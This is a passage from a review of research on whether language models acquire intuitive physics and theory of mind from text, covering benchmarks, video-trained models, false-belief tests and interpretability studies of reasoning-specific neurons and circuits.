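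The best physical results should be treated with some caution. "Fabric" often appears near "fold" and "liquid" near "pour", so a model can match these pairs without knowing much about materials. A simple measure of word association between context and target predicted which items the models would find easy, but not which ones people would. The score of 0.92 for physical dynamics came from phi-1.5, a small model trained largely on text written by other language models. It scored higher than people, but on only 75 items. Such text may spell out things that human writers leave unsaid, though the benchmark can't confirm that this explains the score.

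People made mistakes too. Many accepted that if a bakery is north of Chao and he turns around, the bakery is then south of him. A model that learned perfectly from human writing might learn this mistake.

Physical knowledge also seems to require much more text than grammar does. The four small models in *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) were trained on 10 million words, less than half of what a five-year-old has heard by the estimate used for Chinchilla. They scored 69 to 70 per cent at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but only 50 to 51 per cent on EWoK, which is chance. The models in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), trained on conversations, also scored close to chance on EWoK, but they were nearly as poor at grammar.

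Larger models' performance still depends on how researchers present the problem. When Han and colleagues tested physical reasoning in their study of separate neurons, they used verbal problems, such as whether an object floats or sinks. They had to put two solved examples in many of the prompts because accuracy was too low without them. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) reviews a wider set of benchmarks and concludes that strong reasoning in language generally doesn't make a model reliable at physical prediction. It proposes running the physics in a separate simulator and using patterns in the results to help a language model reason about them.

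### Comparing people and models on the same experiments

A model can get physical questions right without judging them as people do. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, gave 50 models the instructions, materials and questions from 258 psychology experiments. The newest model came out in April 2026. For each experiment, they squared the correlation between the model's average answers and people's average answers. The result, R², is the share of the variation in people's answers that the model's answers account for.

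The best R² was 0.59 for experiments in text, 0.58 for those with images and 0.43 for those with videos. Two halves of the human participants agreed with each other far more closely, at 0.92 or above after a standard correction for sample size. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people least on physical reasoning, with an average R² of 0.33 for images and 0.24 for videos.

In one experiment, participants saw an object covered by a cloth and had to choose which of two uncovered objects matched it. The correct answer was a bicycle, which 97 per cent of the 29 participants chose. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 chose a table every time, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so nine times out of ten. Gemini's explanation was that the cloth outlined a flat surface with four legs. People solve the problem by thinking about how cloth settles over a shape, whereas the models treated the cloth's shape as the object's shape.

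These results are weak evidence about learning from text alone, because the models had learned from images and gone through post-training. The experiments also test vision along with physical reasoning. A model that misjudges where a ball is will mispredict where it goes, even if it reasons correctly about physics. Wu, Wang and colleagues note that the physics experiments tended to use complex, continuous scenes, while experiments on other topics more often used still images or simple grids.

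The low scores probably don't mean that the models were better than people. In the eleven experiments with a reported accuracy, not all of them about physics, people averaged 0.79 and Gemini 0.73, which was not a significant difference. Gemini also tended to match people's answers more closely in the experiments where its accuracy was highest relative to theirs.

### Learning physics from video

Video shows the motion that words leave out, so it is a useful comparison. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) uses the *violation-of-expectation* test from research on infants. In this test, infants watch two nearly identical scenes, one of which is physically impossible. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and either comes out the other side or vanishes. Infants tend to look longer at the impossible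 event, which researchers take as a sign of surprise.

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA, a network that learns by filling in missing parts of videos. It doesn't predict the missing pixels. An encoder f turns the visible part of the video into a list of numbers, a predictor p uses them to predict the numbers for the missing part, and training reduces the gap between this prediction and the actual numbers. During the test, V-JEPA sees the start of a video and predicts the rest. Its surprise is

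‖p(f(past)) − f′(future)‖₁,

where f′ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The network passes if the impossible video produces more surprise than the possible one.

V-JEPA chose correctly 98 per cent of the time on the IntPhys benchmark, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel, where chance is 50 per cent. On a private version of IntPhys, it did at least as well as people. VideoMAEv2, which predicts the missing pixels, did only slightly better than an untrained network. One likely reason is that much of a pixel predictor's training goes into details such as texture, while V-JEPA can ignore whatever it can't predict. The two networks were also trained on different videos, which may account for some of the gap.

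Two multimodal language models trained mostly on text, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also scored close to chance, but they were tested differently. The researchers couldn't measure their surprise in the same way, so they showed each model both videos and asked which was impossible. A model might have useful expectations about motion and still be unable to report them.

V-JEPA scored above 70 per cent on every property the researchers tested in this comparison, even when it was trained on only 128 hours of different videos. However, the researchers kept the total amount of training equal to 30 years of video, so it was trained on each clip about 2,000 times. V-JEPA was also no better than an untrained network at detecting violations of solidity or impossible collisions, both of which infants notice.

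Garrido and colleagues concluded that a network can acquire intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects. Later results suggest this was too optimistic. Su and colleagues used IntPhys2, a newer benchmark that adds moving cameras, changing shadows and more natural obstructions. People score 96 per cent, but the V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of video scored 54 per cent, and a larger successor trained on 1.73 million hours scored 52. The simple scenes in the older benchmarks may explain part of the earlier success.

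To give V-JEPA something closer to a child's experience, Su and colleagues also trained it on 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months. It scored 50 per cent. The footage is still a small part of what a child sees, and the cameras didn't record what the children felt or were trying to do. Su and colleagues think a learner may need to connect its own actions with what it sees.

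Multimodal language models have improved since 2025. In the *CogGym* comparison, the R² for all video experiments rose from 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.43 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the physics experiments remained the weakest. But V-JEPA didn't form reliable expectations about objects in realistic scenes even after training on a million hours of video. So when a text-only model is bad at physics, missing information in the text may be only part of the reason, because networks can also fail to learn physics from data that shows it directly.

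### Does reading prepare a model to see?

A model trained only on text might learn more about the physical world than it can express in words, and this could help it learn to interpret images. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, tested this by training language models on text and then connecting each one to a separate vision network. They trained each combined system on a million captioned images and 3.5 million instruction examples, about 2 million of which included images, then tested it on questions about pictures from 16 benchmarks.

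Models trained on more text generally did better on tasks involving pictures. To find out which text helped, the researchers trained 16 models with 3 billion weights each, giving each model 30 billion tokens from a single kind of source, such as law, food or computer code. The models that did best on tasks such as counting objects and judging their arrangement in space were trained on code, mathematics, academic writing, or descriptive text about subjects such as art and food.

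A small amount of descriptive text was crucial, but adding more soon stopped helping. Text with a lot of reasoning kept helping as its share of the training data grew, and its benefits carried over to many kinds of visual problem. Recognising what is in a picture depended more on the vision network and the training with images.

Most of this benefit therefore seems to come from general reasoning and some basic knowledge of how things look. If models had mainly learned how objects behave, more descriptions of the physical world should have kept helping. The benchmark questions are also mostly about still pictures, charts and printed words, so they hardly test whether a model can predict what will happen next. Some of the gains may not involve vision at all, since the researchers found that models can answer some visual questions from the wording alone.

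Han, Tong and colleagues also cite work in which language models wrote programs that drew two- and three-dimensional scenes well enough to help train vision networks. This is better evidence of spatial knowledge, because the program must specify where everything goes. Code may be the main exception to the rule that text describes motion coarsely. A video game program specifies a ball's exact position and speed and updates them many times a second until the ball lands. Training on thousands of such programs exposes a network to quantitative simulation written out step by step, but these experiments didn't test whether the network uses anything similar when it processes a description of a marble rolling off a table.

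## Can theory of mind be learned from text?

Writers rarely mention ordinary physical events, such as a cup staying on a table, but they write a great deal about people. Novels, gossip and advice columns are full of people who want things, hide things and misunderstand each other, and the writer often explains why the misunderstanding happened. Text can also provide evidence of mental states it never mentions, because what people write depends on what they believe. For example, someone who emails a colleague to ask which room the meeting is in presumably doesn't know that the boss cancelled it. In the EWoK benchmark, the average model did better on social interactions than on any physical subject.

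### Deaf children and conversation

Deaf children of hearing parents can help test how much language contributes to theory of mind in people. Many have little access to language in their first years, because they can't hear speech and nobody at home signs, but they usually have no other developmental problems. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that these children often learn language several years late and are also late to understand false beliefs. The delay in understanding false beliefs appears even when the test uses as few words as possible, so trouble following the question doesn't fully explain it. Children with larger vocabularies and a better grasp of sentences about what somebody thinks were more likely to succeed, as Heyes's account would predict.

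The delay is also visible in the brain. *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children* describes a study of 33 signing children aged 4 to 12. Twelve of them were first exposed to sign language up to seven years late, and their right temporoparietal junction responded less selectively to stories about mental states than that of children of the same age who had signed from birth. The late-exposed children's responses looked more like those of younger children who had known a language for about as long.

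Children who learn to sign late also have fewer conversations at home. *Training deaf college students to improve their theory of mind* suggests that conversations about mental states matter because they draw children's attention to what others think and feel. Good language skills may not be enough without such conversations. *Theory of Mind and Reading Comprehension in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Signing Children* found theory-of-mind delays even among children with stronger sign language, and points to how well parents adapt to their child's point of view as a possible reason.

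Some findings fit this account less well. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study in which the age when deaf young adults had learned to sign did not predict their theory of mind, though few of them had signed from birth. The infant experiments that are hard for Heyes to explain are also hard to explain here, and *False belief understanding in deaf children* cites some with babies as young as six months. Overall, there is good evidence that language helps theory of mind develop, but much weaker evidence that language alone would be enough, because all these children could also watch people's faces and actions.

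### The false-belief task

The story about Max and his chocolate is a variant of one that the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children in the early 1980s. They asked each child where the boy would look for his chocolate. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that in that study none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original cupboard, compared with 57 per cent of those aged four to six and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine.

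### Early passes and small alterations

In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 could pass tests like this. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) gives its score as 93 per cent, about the level of a nine-year-old. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 per cent when the next sentence was about what Sam believed was in the bag, and "popcorn" 100 per cent when it was about what she would see on opening it.

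The same month, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed the story so that Sam should no longer expect chocolate.

| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" as Sam's belief |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it contains popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

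In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would think the cat was in the basket, but it predicted the same of Mark, who had moved it. The model could have learned from many similar stories that people look for things in the wrong place. Its answers also changed with details that had nothing to do with what the characters believed. In the version with the transparent bag, an extra space between two sentences changed its prediction of which food Sam was delighted to find.

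Kosinski had argued that either these models had a theory of mind or psychologists needed to rethink the tests they had used on people for decades. Ullman denied that we have to choose. If a machine correctly answered a hundred questions like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but failed completely on 213 × 261, we would conclude that it had memorised answers, not that it was 99 per cent of the way to multiplying. The same questions could still be a fair test for a child, because we know more about how children are likely to solve them.

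The 2024 version of Kosinski's study used forty new tasks written by an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of them, which *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the level of a six-year-old.

A larger study, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024), compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with a total of 1,907 people. The models and the people got nearly everything right on standard false-belief stories, including newly written ones. The GPT models again did badly on alterations like Ullman's, but people also failed on half of them, so the alterations were less trivial than they looked. Some also test physical knowledge, since a reader who forgets that John can see through a glass chest may still understand beliefs.

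Strachan and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could give a wrong answer even when it seemed to have made the right inference. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes that Jill will replace them. GPT-4 usually said there wasn't enough information to tell whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. But when the researchers asked which was more likely, it always said that Lisa didn't know. They suspected that it had been too cautious to commit to the most likely explanation. Llama 2 did better than people on the original question, but apparently only because it tended to say that characters didn't know things.

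### What next-token prediction achieves by itself

All the models in that comparison had gone through post-training. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 openly available models, many of them without instruction tuning. The researchers used 192 short passages in which one character moves an object while another is either present or absent. As in EWoK, they compared probabilities, in this case those each model gave to the two locations as the last word of the passage.

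Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best were right 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82.7 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. A tenfold increase in weights was associated with a gain of about 8 percentage points. Instruction tuning made no significant difference, and the best group included a model without it.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tracked how the OLMo 2 family of models did on the same passages. The models' training text is public, so the researchers could confirm that it didn't include the passages. The table shows how often two of the models chose the right location when tested at the end of their main training on next-token prediction, before any post-training. Half the passages ended with a phrase like "goes to get the book from the", and half with one like "thinks the book is in the".

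| Weights | Did the character see the move? | Correct after "goes to get" | Correct after "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | No | 54% | 94% |
| 13 billion | Yes | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | No | 83% | 98% |
| 32 billion | Yes | 75% | 35% |

After "thinks", the smaller model chose the original location in 94 per cent of the stories where the character had missed the move, but also in 81 per cent of those where she had watched it. It had mostly learned to associate "thinks" with false beliefs. This is reasonable to learn from human writing, because a writer who knows that a belief is true will often use "knows" instead. The researchers also isolated the difference that "thinks" made to the activations of a smaller, instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model. When they added this difference to the model's activations on the "goes to get" passages, its answers shifted towards the original location,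 even though the wording hadn't changed.

The larger model did better. After "goes to get", it chose the original location 83 per cent of the time when the character had missed the move and 25 per cent of the time when she had seen it. A model trained only to predict text can therefore learn to take account of what a character has seen, although a single verb can still lead to a wrong answer.

### Current models on new tests

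Newer models make far fewer mistakes on stories about characters' beliefs. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked models for the probability that a character would look in each of several containers. GPT-5 assigned a probability of about 100 per cent to the container that matched the character's belief, whereas GPT-4o often made mistakes. But *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that models sometimes write in their reasoning that a problem is a classic false-belief test. Those models may also recall how such tests usually end.

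Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tried to avoid this with a game in which a model has to act on what other players believe. For example, the model's teammate puts an apple in a bag and leaves the room. An opponent then moves the apple to a box and puts a ball in the bag. The teammate must then say what is in the bag, and a correct answer earns one point. Before that, the model can give up half a point to tell its teammate about the ball, which is worth doing here but would be a waste if the teammate had watched the switch.

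Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to choose an action in a game without writing out any reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the most recent ones matched people at judging what others knew and wanted. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect. The human group had only ten people, but that was enough to show that the game was playable.

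Without written reasoning, models tended to give their teammate the information even when the teammate already had it. As in the OLMo 2 experiment, they did worst when someone's belief was true. Six of the models were right 99.7 per cent of the time when Ackerman asked what a mistaken teammate believed, so they could report a false belief more easily than they could use it. But the better models also showed signs of keeping track of beliefs. Extra changes in what the players knew made them less accurate, while extra events that changed nobody's knowledge made little difference.

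Without written reasoning, no model did much better than chance at recognising that it might have missed something while out of the room. People found this no harder than judging what others knew. A single system for reasoning about minds, applied equally to oneself and to others, wouldn't be expected to do so much worse when applied to oneself.

Games against an opponent also avoid familiar stories. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned to different depths about the player's next move. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and beat the human average. But higher earnings don't always mean better mind reading. In a second game, Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much more when the researchers told it to predict its opponent's move first, but its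 predictions were worse than chance. Players who changed their choices more often tended to earn more, which may explain part of the gain.

### How a Llama model looks up a belief

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) examined how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model with 80 layers, answers questions about very simple stories. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the answer is "coffee". For the same question about Bob, the answer is "unknown", unless the story says that he could see what Carla was doing.

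The model seems to find the answer in four steps:

1. It marks each character, container and drink with an *ordering ID*, a pattern of activity that records whether it came first or second. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the IDs for Carla and the cup alongside the ID for the coffee.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their IDs to the end of the prompt. Attention uses them to look back for the drink stored with matching IDs, and retrieves that drink's ID, "second".
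4. It uses this ID to look back again, and retrieves the word "coffee".

An ID used this way is like a *pointer* in a computer program, which records where to find a value instead of the value itself.

The best evidence for this comes from copying activations between two stories. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the right answer is "tea", the first drink. Prakash and colleagues copied the model's activations at the end of the second prompt into the same place in the first. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as we would expect if it had already retrieved the word. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but isn't the right answer to either question. The copied activations held a pointer to the first drink, and the model then used it to look up the drink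 in the original story. This result was consistent across 80 pairs of stories, and it is difficult to explain if the model had only learned to associate Carla with coffee.

Another lookback handles what characters can see. The model appears to attach an ID to the sentence stating that Bob can observe Carla, and later uses it to add what Carla knows to what Bob knows. Replacing the activations for "cannot observe" with those for "can observe" changed the answer from "unknown" to the right drink, but only in layers 10 to 23. Replacing the activations for the question worked only after layer 31. Between those layers, the researchers had to replace both, which makes sense if the model needs a pointer in one place to match an address in the other. They are less sure exactly what information this lookback retrieves.

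These stories have only two characters, each with a separate container, and neither changes what the other has done, so Bob can lack knowledge but never has a false belief. The researchers also used only stories that the model already answered correctly. They report that the mechanism extends to BigToM, a more varied set of stories that includes false beliefs. But most of the mechanism is general bookkeeping, which would work just as well for recording which box contains which toy. Only the last lookback is specifically about minds, and in these stories the text states who can see whom. In Max's story, by contrast, the reader has to work out that he can't see the kitchen from outside.

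### Theory of mind and what speakers mean

If a model has a general way of representing minds, it should also use it to understand what people mean by what they say. Suppose you are next to a closed window and a friend says, "It's a bit hot in here". To realise that she is asking you to open it, you need to think about what she wants and what she expects you to notice. Linguists call this *pragmatic* understanding, and brain-imaging studies suggest that in people it uses some of the same machinery as theory of mind.

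Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, looked for the same overlap in language models. Across 48 models, those that scored higher on theory of mind tended to score higher on pragmatics (r = 0.68). Theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than two general language tests did. More capable models may just do better at both, so the researchers also looked inside 20 of them.

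The researchers borrowed the localizer method from brain imaging. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of her 20 euros, but a glitch changes the offer to 1 euro and Ben angrily rejects it. One question is what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question is how much money he ends up with. The researchers selected the units whose activity differed most between the two kinds of question, taking at most the top 1 per cent. They repeated this with stories about false beliefs, irony and lying, and moral responsibility. Then they set the selected units to zero and tested the model again. For comparison, they also tested it with the same number of units removed from those that differed least.

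Removing the theory-of-mind units lowered performance by 0.25 on theory of mind and 0.30 on pragmatics, measured on a log-odds scale. A model that had scored 70 per cent on both would fall to about 64 and 63 per cent. But removing the control units lowered performance nearly as much. The differences were small but statistically reliable, at 0.06 and 0.07, or between 1 and 2 percentage points for the same model.

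The effect varied widely between the sets of stories included in this average. The units found with economic games like Ben's had by far the clearest effect on pragmatics, 0.50 more than the control. The units found with false-belief stories had a moderate effect. Surprisingly, the units found with stories about irony and lying, which are closest to pragmatics, did no more damage than the control units.

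It is also unclear whether the damage was specific to social reasoning. On average, removing the theory-of-mind units didn't reliably reduce scores on the general language tests, but the researchers couldn't establish that it harmed pragmatics more than language. Removing the units from the economic games did reduce language scores. In a further test of 13 models, for most of the story sets used to find units, removing those units did the most harm to tracking which objects were in which boxes. This fits the bookkeeping in the Llama model, and suggests that part of what theory of mind and pragmatics share is not specific to reasoning about minds.

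If the two abilities do share machinery, it is easier to see how text prediction could produce it. Stories about false beliefs are rare, so learning to handle them barely lowers the average loss. Hints, jokes and polite requests are common in dialogue, so machinery that helps with those would lower the loss much more. Sharing would also make it less likely that a model solves each kind of test with a separate trick. The model could still have a module for minds. Sperber and Girotto, for instance, regard the human module for understanding speakers as part of theory of mind. Sharing would not settle whether social reasoning as a whole has its own neurons, separate from those for physics or logic.

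### Minds or the conventions of stories

When a story mentions that somebody moved the chocolate while Max was out, Max usually goes on to look in the wrong place, and a model could predict the ending from this convention alone. Stories in which the character knows the truth help to test for this, and they give strong evidence that models use such conventions. GPT-3.5 predicted that Mark would look for the cat where he knew it wasn't, and the OLMo 2 models often treated "thinks" as a sign of a mistake. But conventions don't easily explain why swapping a pointer made Llama answer "beer", or why the best recent models do so well in Ackerman's game. Those models probably do keep track of who knows what, at least when they can write out their reasoning. It is harder to say how much of this ability comes from predicting text, since all of them have had post-training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues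 suggest training models on text that leaves out the standard false-belief stories. A model that still passed the test couldn't have learned the answer from those stories.

People seem to use conventions too. In Trott and colleagues' experiment, the word "thinks" also made people more likely to expect the character to be mistaken, and this effect was about as large as the average effect across the language models. But people's answers depended much more than the models' did on whether the character had seen the object move.

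## Do language models use separate neurons for separate kinds of reasoning?

A model that can keep track of both beliefs and falling objects might use the same neurons for both or different neurons for each, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

Simpler networks had already developed specialised parts without anyone designing them. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, studied networks that recognise images. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, networks trained only on objects or only on faces did badly with the other, while those trained on both split into separate systems. The early stages of processing served both tasks, and the final stages included parts dedicated to faces. The networks also separated other visual categories to varying degrees.

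Han and colleagues cite another early example, in which small recurrent networks learned 20 simple tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to monkeys. Many of the networks developed groups of neurons for operations that several tasks shared, such as responding in the opposite direction to a signal. Silencing one group mainly impaired the tasks that used it. But the groups depended heavily on the formula chosen to convert a neuron's input into its output. With some formulas, about 80 per cent of the networks formed only two groups, the fewest the analysis allowed. So a network that learns many tasks won't necessarily divide them among its neurons.

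### Looking for a language network

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed the localizer that neuroscientists use to find the language network in people. They gave 18 language models 240 sentences and 240 lists of non-words, and recorded the numbers that each layer passes on to the next. Each number is the output of one unit, and a Llama model with 32 layers of 4,096 units has 131,072 in total. The researchers selected the 1 per cent of units that responded most strongly to sentences compared with non-words, and set their outputs to zero.

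Removing the language units severely impaired the models' language. Given the words "The quick brown fox", the undamaged models continued with "jumps over the lazy dog". Mistral-7B still did so after losing a random 1 per cent of its units, but after losing its language units it repeated "fool". Across ten models, zeroing just an eighth of 1 per cent of the units noticeably lowered scores on tests of grammar and language understanding.

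The same approach worked less well for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for formal-reasoning units by comparing hard sums with easy ones, and for theory-of-mind units by comparing ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs. Removing the formal-reasoning units should have done the most harm on the hardest mathematics problems if those units supported demanding thought, but this happened in only three of ten models. Removing the theory-of-mind units had the expected effect in four.

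A follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), tested 11 language models and five models that also process images, with up to 90 billion weights. Removing the units the localizers selected did no more harm overall than removing random units or the least responsive ones. Removing the arithmetic units even lowered theory-of-mind scores more than removing the theory-of-mind units did. Jamaa and colleagues suspect that the localizers were too narrow, since one used only 20 stories and the other only addition and subtraction.

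*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports a similar difference in a model whose training encouraged an orderly spatial layout of its units. Units selected for demanding arithmetic scored 0.54 on a standard scale of selectivity for it, while those selected for mental states scored only 0.15 for theirs. Han and colleagues point out that the study didn't test whether the two sets overlapped or whether the model depended on them.

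Even the strong result for language may have another explanation. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, note that a few units in these models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activity is likely to select these units, while a random sample will usually miss most of them. Setting them to zero could severely damage a model's output even if they have no specific role in language.

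AlKhamissi and colleagues also acknowledge that a model without its language units can't do any task presented in words. People with aphasia, by contrast, can often still do arithmetic. The experiment shows that some units matter far more than others, but it can't show that reasoning survives when language fails.

### Circuits for grammar and circuits for reasoning

Hanna and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by looking for *circuits*, small sets of connections inside a network that are enough to do a task when researchers disrupt everything else. They used Mahowald and colleagues' distinction between formal competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, and functional competence, which is using language to reason and get things done in the world. Because the human brain handles these separately, Mahowald and colleagues suggested that models might need separate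 mechanisms too.

There were five main tasks of each kind. A formal task was to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", and a functional one was to name the capital of France. Hanna and colleagues paired each problem with a corrupted version that has a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet". They then ran the original problem, but replaced the signals outside the circuit with those from the corrupted version. The circuit's *faithfulness* is

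F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀),

where m is the whole model's score, m₀ is its score on the corrupted version and m_C is the score when only the circuit receives the original signals.

Suppose the score is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones. If the model scores 0.7 on the original, −0.7 on the corrupted version and 0.5 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is 1.2/1.4, or about 0.86. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. On average, these circuits contained only about 1 to 3 per cent of a model's connections.

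Hanna and colleagues found that the circuits for different formal tasks had little in common, though they should have overlapped a lot if models had a unified language network like the human one. To measure overlap, they divided the number of connections two circuits shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. The median was 0.15 for two formal tasks and 0.11 for a formal and a functional task.

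They also tested how well the circuit for one task could do another. A formal circuit typically recovered about 11 per cent of the model's performance on another formal task, compared with 1 and 5 per cent between formal and functional tasks. These figures are all low, but when the researchers grouped the tasks by which circuits could do them, the formal tasks fell into the same group. Two circuits that share few connections can still partly do each other's tasks if the shared connections are the important ones.

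Language models may rely more on shared units within grammar. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2026) reports that a model uses common units for several kinds of agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject. The pattern also appeared in Russian and Chinese. Across 57 languages, those with similar syntax shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

Hanna and colleagues used five models without instruction tuning, so their results are better evidence than most about next-token prediction. The results suggest that grammar and other abilities are already partly separate before post-training. But the functional tasks ranged from recalling capitals to tracking what is in a box, so the study couldn't show whether different kinds of reasoning are separate from one another.

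### Minimal pairs and attribution patching

To study that question, Han and colleagues gave 46 tasks to six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion weights. Eight tasks tested language, 20 tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine tested physical reasoning and nine tested social reasoning.

Every task consists of *minimal pairs*, two versions of a problem that differ slightly but have different answers:

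| Kind of task | Original | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The actresses… (stand) | The actress… (stands) |
| Formal | 149 + 577 + 205 = (931) | 149 + 574 + 205 = (928) |
| Physical | A hollow rubber duck in the bath (floats) | A heavy iron chain in a swimming pool (sinks) |
| Social | Ali just won the competition (joyful) | Ali just lost the competition (sad) |

To find the neurons that matter for a task, a researcher could replace one neuron's activation with its value from the alternative version, see how the answer changes, and repeat this for every neuron. These models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons of the kind Han and colleagues studied, so this would take far too long. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once:

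attributionᵢ = (zᵢ(original) − zᵢ(alternative)) × ∇ᵢL.

Here zᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and L measures how strongly the model favours the original answer over the alternative. The gradient ∇ᵢL is how quickly L changes as zᵢ changes.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 after "The keys on the table" and 1 after "The key on the table", and its gradient is 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. Changing its activation from 3 to 1 should therefore lower the model's preference for "are" by about 0.4, which cuts the odds of "are" against "is" by about a third. A neuron scores zero if its activation is the same in both versions or if it has no influence on the verb.

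The estimate is a linear approximation, so it can be wrong when the effect of a change in activation isn't proportional to the size of the change. Han and colleagues therefore used the scores to choose neurons, then tested those neurons by ablation.

### Results from six models

For each task, they selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons. They measured overlap as Hanna and colleagues did, dividing the number of neurons that two tasks share by the number that appear in at least one of the two sets. Overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for two tasks of the same kind and 3.0 per cent for tasks of different kinds. All six models showed more overlap between tasks of the same kind.

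Next, they took the neurons that were important for one task and disrupted them during another. For instance, they might find the neurons important for judging whether objects float or sink, then ask the model whether a bowling ball on a tall thin stand is stable. During this second task, they would set those neurons to the values produced by a question about a paperweight lying flat on a desk. If the model's answer changes to "stable", the neurons contribute to both tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were of the same kind, and by 2.5 points when they were of different kinds.

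| Kind of task | Overlap, same kind | Overlap, other kinds | Accuracy lost, same kind | Accuracy lost, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The last two columns give the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after disrupting neurons that matter for the kind of task in that row. The result is weakest for social reasoning. Disrupting its neurons lowered accuracy four times as much on social tasks as on others, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Disrupting the neurons for other kinds of task also lowered social accuracy by 3.7 points, nearly half as much as disrupting the social neurons did.

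Han and colleagues also had a program sort the tasks into four groups using only the overlap between their neurons. The groups matched the four kinds of task with a score of 0.78, on an index where a perfect match scores 1 and chance scores about 0. The researchers didn't tell the program which tasks belonged together, but they did tell it to make four groups.

Neurons for different kinds of reasoning were mostly in the same middle and late layers. Only the language neurons were common in the early layers, which would make sense if the model has to work out what a sentence means before it can reason about it.

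In an informal demonstration, Han and colleagues asked one model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Disabling the model's language neurons caused grammatical mistakes, but it still got the physics right. When they disabled its physical-reasoning neurons instead, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. This single example shows the double dissociation that AlKhamissi and colleagues' method couldn't produce, but the averages in the table are better evidence of the same separation between language and physical reasoning.

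### How separate the neurons are

The average loss of 25.9 points makes the separation across all four kinds of reasoning and language look too strong. The 20 formal tasks account for 380 of the 580 comparisons between tasks of the same kind, or about two-thirds. Giving each of the four kinds equal weight would lower the average to about 19 points.

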